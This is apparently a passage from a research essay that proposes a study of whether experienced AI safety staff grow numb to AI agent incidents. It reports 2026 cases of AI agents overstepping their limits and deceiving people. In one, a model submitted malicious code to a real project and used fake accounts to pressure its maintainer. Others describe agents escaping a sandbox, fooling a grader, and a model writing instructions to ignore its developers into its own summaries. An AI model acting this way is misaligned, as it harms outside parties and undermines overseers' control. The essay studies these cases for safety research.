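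Kapoor and Narayanan find it reassuring that the behavior became public while such agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. Cotra draws the opposite lesson, pointing out that these agents were trying to fool an automatic grader and had made little effort to deceive human investigators. This resembles the two ways of reading a near miss, as a disaster that did not occur or as one that almost happened. The disagreement seems to come from different theories of what future agents will do, and could arise without either side being numb to incidents.

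### Two assessments of the AI Security Institute's test

The second incident allows a closer comparison because the institute and the model's developer both examined detailed records of what the model did. In its first report, UK AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts in a failed attempt to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it.

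The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking, so outsiders could reasonably blame the test as well as the model. Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said nobody should run such a test without monitoring it. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, agreed that the institute should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start, but called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". They differed about how much the missing monitoring mattered, perhaps because Martin has spent his career defending networks and Hobbhahn tests AI models.

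The institute and Anthropic were both restrained when the news came out on August 4. According to The Record, the institute asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely.

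On October 23 UK AISI and Anthropic both published fuller, harsher assessments. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) called the incident serious even though it had caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. It also called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

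The institute's full study gives reasons for this severity. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described its human targets as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model was using just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, the model usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

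Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's faulty arguments always supported continuing the task. They also ran 100 other simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Six of the eight models they tested did so at least occasionally.

Anthropic's judgment had been growing harsher. On July 30, according to Forkast, it had characterized separate incidents in its own tests as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed those incidents and the institute's to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It noted that Anthropic had described both issues in earlier reports on its models. Having seen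 these issues before evidently had not stopped the company from judging them severely.

Anthropic did not play the evidence down, even though it had a commercial interest in its model and could have used the institute's test design as an easy excuse. This counts against the idea that insiders always give milder judgments, but only to a limited extent, because Anthropic knew that the institute would publish on the same day and that METR would review the incident. Expecting that scrutiny may have made it more careful, as outgoing audit partners in China seem to be when a successor is about to go through their work.

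Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some that involved internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR's outside review, and the transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then extended its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

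Although published separately, the two assessments were also not fully independent, because the institute and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings as they worked. The institute had its own interest in the outcome, since focusing on the model's alignment draws some attention away from the lack of monitoring. It did acknowledge in its August report that its design choices had to some degree made the behavior possible.

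They still disagreed on one point, which was why newer Anthropic models attacked much less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations differ on whether to credit better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. In their scenarios, Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. A developer that condemns an older model's conduct may still be too optimistic about the model it sells now, so anyone looking for bias among insiders should compare their judgments of current models as well as of past incidents.

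### The missing comparison

Cotra's alarm shows that long exposure to AI risk does not always dull people's reactions, and Anthropic's assessment shows that developers do not always minimize incidents. But these cases cannot be used to estimate the gap between veterans' and newcomers' judgments, because the judges differed in too many other ways. The table below shows these differences for the Hugging Face incident.

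| | What OpenAI's on-call staff knew on June 27 | What investigators knew in late August |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The test need not stop (on-call staff) | A "warning shot" (the company) |
| Outsiders | No judgment | Far more severe than expected (Cotra) |

The on-call staff and Cotra had different information, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of who was judging. In the right-hand column, the judges had roughly the same information and differed little, although that column compares a company's statement with one person's essay. The left-hand column would test habituation better, but no outsider judged the evidence of June 27 before learning about the break-in. Outsiders could fill the empty cell by judging a case file that stops at that date, provided that they did not recognize the incident.

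More incidents of this kind would not solve the problem, because the public mostly hears about grave ones. Habituation is usually strongest for mild stimuli, so staff could become steadily less responsive to minor alerts and still agree with outsiders about every famous incident. The people who comment in public are also unusual in having strong views or an organization to represent. An engineer who thought the affair was overblown might never write about it.

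## How to run the comparison among AI safety staff

In the incidents of 2026, veterans and newcomers never judged the same evidence at the same moment. A laboratory could run that comparison with about 90 people, each giving an hour or two. In the proposed protocol, 29 veterans and 58 newcomers read the same 20 case files and say how serious each incident is and what they would do about it. Half the newcomers first read a factual briefing. Later, a separate group of recruits rates files on joining and again after a year. For grouping, a veteran has at least three years in AI safety and a newcomer at most six months, but the study also records the other two kinds of exposure.

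### Building the case files

Ten files describe types of incident the veterans have handled many times, and ten describe types new to nearly everyone. Habituation is at least partly specific to its stimulus, so a difference between the two halves is more informative than the overall gap.

Familiar types of incident are easy to find in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions. The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on September 16, 2026 are a good source of new types. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which an unreleased model kept summaries of its own work and added instructions to them to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms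 the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* covers another candidate, in which OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki.

A few veterans who will not take part in the study can sort the candidate incidents into familiar and new types. They need to do this shortly before the study, because new types soon become familiar. For example, an unauthorized message board for agents was new in May 2026 but famous by September.

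The two halves should otherwise be alike. If the familiar files were all about office software and the new ones all about hacking, a difference in judgments might come from the subject. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) described 2,034 AI incidents in *RiskLens* by features such as application domain, deployment setting and scale, and later added others such as existing safeguards. Researchers could use a similar scheme to pair each familiar file with a similar new one. Both halves should include several mild incidents, where habituation is likely to show most.

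Each file stops at the point where someone had to make a decision, and leaves out what happened next, because knowing the outcome changes people's judgments. OpenAI's alert of June 27 shows what this involves. A file based on OpenAI's technical report might read:

> A company is testing how well its AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents work in a sandbox that is supposed to have no internet access, and some of the usual safeguards are off so that the test shows the agents' full ability. On a Saturday, a monitoring tool detects something inside the research network checking machines for open ports. On-call staff trace this to the test, which is still running. The agents are leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplies software packages, and are using that server to reach other parts of the network.

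The file leaves out that agents had obtained administrator access to the server the day before. OpenAI's investigation established this, but nothing in its timeline suggests that the on-call staff knew. The file also leaves out another team's observation in late May and the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It should also leave out the on-call staff's advice that the test need not stop, because judges might simply agree with it, as a second reader of a fetal heart trace may agree with the first.

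Even a disguised version of this file would be familiar to most people in AI safety in late 2026, so it is better used as an unscored practice file or with judges from outside the field. After each scored file, judges say whether they recognized the particular incident, and the researchers discard the ratings from those who did. Veterans will probably recognize more incidents than newcomers, so the main comparison should use only files that few people in either group recognized.

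### Questions, exposure and roles

For each file, the judge rates severity on the five-point scale and chooses an action:

- record the incident and let the activity continue
- investigate while it continues
- pause it until someone has investigated
- stop it and inform senior leaders

The choice of action does not depend on what a judge means by a rating of 4, and it is closer to what the laboratory needs to know. If veterans give lower ratings than newcomers but stop the same tests, the lower ratings matter much less. Judges also answer separate questions about how surprising the incident was and how likely it is to lead to serious harm if nobody intervenes. They work alone. They see the files in random order because an incident can look milder just after a grave one.

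Judges answer questions about their exposure after the last file, so that the questions do not reveal the purpose of the study. They report their years in AI safety, how often they have handled each type of incident in the files, and how long they have worked with the system or company involved. Researchers can use the answers about incident types to compare each judge's ratings of familiar and unfamiliar types. All judges rate the same events, unlike the participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues.

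Each veteran should be compared with a newcomer in the same role, but this doesn't remove other differences that come with seniority. For instance, a veteran may own more of the company's shares or may have designed the safeguards that failed.

The briefing tests whether knowledge explains the gap between veterans' and newcomers' judgments. Researchers randomly choose half the newcomers to read a few pages on what the veterans know, including how many similar incidents there have been, how they ended, what the agents could access and how well the backups work. The briefing must contain only checkable facts. If veterans write it freely, they may add that "we see this all the time", and newcomers would learn the local attitude along with the facts.

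### Correcting for how people use the scale

People in the Indian state of Kerala are among the longest-lived in the country but report the highest rate of illness, while people in Bihar, which has poor medical facilities, live shorter lives and report one of the lowest rates. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote this example from the economist Amartya Sen to show how badly ratings can mislead when people understand a question differently. To correct for this, they use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Because everyone rates the same invented person, differences in those ratings show how respondents use the scale.

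Judges would rate the incident case files first and then about five vignettes in random order. Suppose there are only three vignettes, describing a mild, a moderate and a grave mishap. A newcomer rates them 2, 3 and 5 and gives an incident a 4. A veteran rates them 1, 2 and 4 and gives the same incident a 3. Their incident ratings differ by one point, but both judges place the incident between the moderate and grave mishaps. The simplest correction replaces each incident rating with its position among the judge's own vignette ratings, which makes the two judges agree.

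The vignettes should describe incidents that don't involve AI, such as a flooded archive or a hospital that loses a day's records in a power cut. If veterans have become numb to AI incidents, they will also give low ratings to vignettes about AI, and the correction will remove the effect the study is meant to detect.

But vignettes about subjects other than AI make the method's two assumptions harder to satisfy. The first is that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes and the case files, which is less likely when the vignettes are about floods and the files are about AI. The second is that everyone sees the same severity in a vignette, apart from random error. A security engineer who has spent years restoring hospital systems may judge the severity of the power cut differently from how others do. Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) strictly tested these assumptions for widely used health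 vignettes because it was unclear whether such vignettes worked as intended.

The researchers should therefore report the gap both with and without the correction. If the correction removes the gap in ratings but veterans still let more tests run, it has probably removed a real difference between the groups. A pilot can identify poor vignettes, and *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for choosing among them.

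### Choosing a reference standard

Vignettes can show that two groups use a scale differently, but not which group judges the incidents correctly. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), an FAQ on the method, gives examples of outside standards that can settle this, such as public records of whether people voted. AI incidents have no such records. The possible substitutes are later outcomes, expert panels, existing severity scales and an AI model's ratings.

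**Later outcomes.** What happened after an incident is relevant, but a single outcome depends heavily on luck. Nobody could rerun the Challenger launch, but researchers can sometimes rerun an incident involving an AI agent, as Järviniemi and colleagues did in simulation with Mythos 5. If an agent destroys the company's records in 12 of 100 such replays, the chance of that outcome is probably between 7 and 20 percent, whatever happened in the original incident. Replays require access to the model, and the model may behave better if the replay looks like a simulation. Replays also show only how likely each outcome is, so someone still has to judge how bad it would be.

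A panel of experts who see the full record could make that judgment, but they may not agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same detailed instructions, but their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

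Averaging more experts' judgments would help if their disagreement were random. By the standard formula, a panel needs about 10 members to reach a reliability of 0.8 when agreement between individuals is 0.30, and about 41 when it is 0.09. But Jafari and colleagues found in interviews that the psychiatrists had different, coherent approaches. For example, one put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. A larger panel would produce a more stable average of incompatible views. Alignment researchers and security engineers could split in the same way over AI incidents.

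Narrower questions may work better. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) checked how well coders agreed on 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed and on which incidents to flag as worst cases. A panel could answer factual questions, such as whether the agent could have reached the backups, before giving an overall rating. Its members should come from outside the laboratory and, if possible, not all be veterans of the field.

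**Severity scales.** Many existing scales grade the harm that has occurred. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates incidents from 0 to 5 for each of several kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies that event as an incident because, according to its AI-written explanation, the harm was real and significant. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that the posts on the German wiki don't fit cleanly into either category. A harm-based scale would also give the June 27 alert a low score, since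 nothing outside OpenAI had yet been harmed.

METR instead grades what the agent did. It scores overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception in four tiers each, according to how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. An agent that tries to evade routine monitoring ranks as more serious than one that cuts a corner, even if neither does damage. This scale suits case files that stop before the outcome. But it leaves out how much harm was possible, so a deceptive agent with access to nothing important could rank above an honest one that nearly wiped a hospital's records.

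OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, introduced with the six disclosures in September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. According to Fried and Sabin, the company discloses a case within six business days if it is ready, within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, and later if it needs a larger one. These deadlines depend on how complicated a case is, so they can't replace a severity scale, since a serious incident can be simple to explain.

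The framework could still supply useful data. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and employees who are overruled can go to senior leaders. A laboratory using it could count how often veterans and newcomers flag the cases they see. The counts would show what people do in ordinary work, though newcomers may also flag more because they are unsure of the rules.

A frozen AI model, whose weights nobody changes, could rate the files every year with the same instructions, and repeated exposure to them would not change how it rates. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested three leading models as judges on a severity scale for the actions of AI agents. Each gave exactly the right grade more than 85 percent of the time, and the three agreed closely with each other (0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect). But when an attack escalated over several steps, all three graded it by its worst single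 step, so every case that belonged at level 6 got a 4. Close agreement between models therefore doesn't show that they rate the gravest incidents correctly.

The frozen model is therefore more useful for detecting changes in the files than for judging whether people's ratings are correct. If it rates next year's files half a point lower than this year's, the files are probably milder, which would be enough to explain a similar fall in people's ratings. The study should use a model with downloadable weights, because companies withdraw older models, and preferably one from a developer whose agents do not appear in the files. METR uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as a grader, although 21 of its 44 incidents come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR limits the model's influence by having it decide only where an incident belongs within its tier.

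For most files, the best available standard would combine replays, to estimate how likely a bad outcome was, with an outside panel's judgment of how bad it would have been. If researchers cannot replay an incident or the panel is split, they should use the file only to measure the gap between veterans' and newcomers' judgments, not to score accuracy.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out the results that each explanation would lead us to expect if it were the only one at work.

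| Explanation | Familiar and new types | After the newcomers' briefing | Against the reference standard | Recruits over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Gap mainly on familiar types, widest for mild incidents | Gap remains | Veterans sort cases no better and miss more serious ones | Ratings fall most for types they have handled often |
| Better knowledge | Gap wherever veterans know something relevant, in either direction | Gap mostly closes | Veterans sort cases better | Ratings move toward the standard, up or down |
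| Selection | Gap on both | Gap remains | No clear prediction | People who stay gave lower ratings at entry than people who left |
| Different use of the scale | Gap on both, which the vignettes remove | Gap remains | Groups sort cases equally well and choose the same actions | Ratings may fall, but chosen actions stay the same |

A gap that appears only on familiar incident types is not enough to show habituation, because veterans also know most about the types they have handled most. The briefing and the reference standard have to separate habituation from knowledge. The briefing may fail to do this because some of what veterans know is hard to write down. For example, an engineer may sense that a log looks wrong without being able to say why. If the gap remains after the briefing but veterans still sort the cases more accurately than newcomers, this unwritten knowledge is a likelier explanation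 than habituation.

A briefing might also close the gap just by reassuring newcomers. If it taught them something, they should lower their ratings for harmless cases and keep them high for serious ones. If they lower all their ratings equally, the briefing has only changed their threshold for concern.

### Recruits at entry and a year later

A single comparison cannot show whether today's veterans were ever more alarmed, so the laboratory also needs to follow people over time. In their first week, new recruits rate 10 of the 20 files, five of familiar types and five of new types. A year later, they rate the other 10. Half the recruits get the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for a change in the recruits. The laboratory asks recruits who leave during the year to rate their second set before they go.

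This would show directly whether the people who left had been more alarmed from the start, and whether the ratings of those who stayed had fallen. But it could not show that time in the job lowered those ratings, because the world also changes in a year.

Researchers who study aging know this problem well. A person's hiring date plus their time in the job always equals the current date. Suppose recruits hired in 2027 give an average rating of 3.8 at entry and 3.6 in 2028, and recruits hired in 2028 start at 3.6. Events in the world might be lowering everyone's ratings by 0.2 a year, with no effect from hiring date or time in the job. Or each year in the job might lower ratings by 0.2, with each new cohort also starting 0.2 lower than the last. Both explanations predict 3.4 for both cohorts in 2029 and identical ratings every year after that, so collecting more data of the same kind can't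 show which is right.

If ratings drop sharply in everyone's first three months, whenever they were hired, a steady trend in the outside world cannot explain the drop. Software engineers who work outside AI could also rate the same sets on the same dates, as a comparison group. If their ratings fall as much as the recruits' do, the job is probably not the cause. This assumes that the outside world affects both groups equally, which it may not, because AI safety staff follow AI news much more closely.

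Newcomers are also an unstable baseline. More than a billion people now use AI, and someone who joins a laboratory in 2029 may have spent years watching agents delete files and apologize. If the veteran–newcomer gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 by then, the veterans may have become more alert, or the newcomers may have arrived already used to such incidents. To tell which, the laboratory should have each year's recruits rate the same few incident files, which it keeps secret. A steady fall in those ratings would be a warning that newcomers are becoming used to incidents, even if the gap had disappeared.

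### How many people the study needs

The necessary number of judges depends on how much their ratings vary. Suppose that judges' general tendencies to rate high or low have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that their ratings of individual files vary around those tendencies with a standard deviation of 0.9. With k files and a gap of G points, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5² + 0.9²/k) / G²

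people. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For 20 files and a gap of 0.4, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.2905 / 0.16, or 28.5, so 29 people per group. Other choices give these numbers:

| Gap to detect | 10 files | 20 files | 40 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.4 points | 33 | 29 | 27 |
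| 0.2 points | 130 | 114 | 106 |

Adding files helps little once there are about 20, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people, so few laboratories could reliably detect a gap of 0.2 on their own.

The difference between familiar and new types is easier to measure, because a harsh judge is harsh on both and this cancels out. With 10 files of each kind, 29 people per group would be enough to detect a gap between the groups that is 0.3 points wider on familiar types. If judges also differ in how they respond to the two kinds, with a standard deviation of 0.3, each group would need 44 people.

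These figures assume that the two groups are the same size and equally varied, that judges do not discuss the files, that the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5, and that no one drops out and no ratings are discarded. The standard deviations are guesses, which should be replaced with estimates from a pilot with a dozen people.

Most importantly, the conclusion applies only to these 20 files. Another set might show a larger or smaller gap. If the true gap varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.4, a study meant to generalize to other such incidents would have only about a 67 percent chance of detecting the gap with 29 people per group. It would need 47 people per group or more files.

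Following recruits over the year takes fewer people, because each is compared with their own earlier ratings. If true changes vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 21 recruits would need to complete both sets to detect an average fall of 0.4. The laboratory would have to start with 27 if it expects a fifth of them not to complete the second set. To show that the recruits' ratings fell by 0.4 more than the outside engineers' ratings, it would need about 41 people in each group.

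### Secrecy and staff who guess the purpose

Reports of internal incidents may be the most interesting files but the hardest to use, because they can reveal security weaknesses, unreleased models or a customer's data, and a newcomer may not yet have permission to read them. Removing the sensitive details may also remove the ones a veteran would have noticed. The simplest solution is to use public incidents for the main study and add a few confidential files for staff who already have access.

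Outsiders who work with confidential material also depend on the company's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, quotes the report's statement that the investigators had planned for two days at OpenAI and that the company invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data. METR says at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Investigators in a veteran–newcomer study should have a similar right to tell readers if a company withholds something important, and that right should be in the contract before anyone sees the results.

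Staff need privacy as well. If managers can see individual answers, newcomers may be afraid of seeming alarmist and veterans of seeming careless. In a small laboratory, a description such as "security engineer, eight years' experience" may identify one person, so only the outside researchers should hold the individual ratings.

Veterans who guess the purpose may rate every incident higher to show that they are still alert. The invitation can truthfully describe the study as research on how staff assess incident reports, and the researchers can explain the comparison afterward. At the end, judges say what they thought the study was about, and the researchers check whether the gap between veterans and newcomers is different among those who guessed correctly. Everyone should take part within a few days of each other, since colleagues will talk about the study.

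This only partly solves the problem, because people who know they are in a study will read more carefully than they would after several alerts on a Saturday night. Judges might spot every serious file in the study and still dismiss similar cases at work. The laboratory should therefore compare the results with its records of real alerts, such as how long staff with different levels of experience took to escalate them.

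### Who should run it

A laboratory's internal red team has access to the material and knows which details matter. But it shares the laboratory's habits, and its members may be veterans whose judgment is in question. It could collect the raw reports, while someone else chooses the files and analyzes the answers.

Outside evaluators such as METR are better placed to do that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of serious AI incidents, with access to complete transcripts, the models involved and the staff. Those investigations would examine why the models misbehaved, but the same access would let researchers write accurate case files and replay the incidents. Evaluators who want to be invited back may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, so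 they should commit in advance to publishing it.

Few laboratories have 58 recent recruits in the right roles, but a government institute can bring several companies together. Judges from different companies would also show whether a gap between veterans and newcomers comes from exposure in general or from one company's culture. The UK AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate. Its experienced staff could also serve as judges, but they should not judge the files about the institute's own test.

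The most practical arrangement is probably for an outside evaluator to run the study at several companies, while a government institute recruits the companies and holds the unchanged files from year to year. A single laboratory could start sooner with a pilot of 10 files, mainly to test the questions.

### What a result should lead to

The laboratory should decide before the study how it will respond to each possible result, since it will be tempted afterward to choose the most comfortable explanation. It should not act on the size of the gap alone, because veterans who know that management wants a smaller gap can produce one by adding half a point to every rating.

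The laboratory should respond fastest when most veterans would let a serious file pass. Staff from another team should recheck real reports of the same type that the laboratory has closed, starting with the most recent. They can do this within days, without waiting to learn why the veterans misjudged the file.

If the results suggest habituation, changing the rules is likely to work better than telling people to be more alert. The laboratory could require a pause for certain alerts, no matter who is on call, as OpenAI now does for the most severe ones. It could also have an experienced colleague from another team review a sample of closed cases. It could test such a change by introducing it in randomly chosen teams first.

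If veterans instead sort the cases better, the laboratory should put their knowledge into the briefing for new staff and keep them on incident review. If the most alarmed recruits are leaving, the laboratory should change how it treats people who raise concerns, because training the veterans would not help. If the two groups only use the scale differently, the laboratory just needs to define each level more clearly.

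New staff may pick up the local standard within weeks, so a laboratory that finds no gap between veterans and newcomers should compare both groups with the outside engineers and the reference standard. If both groups let the same serious incidents pass, the laboratory needs reviewers from elsewhere.
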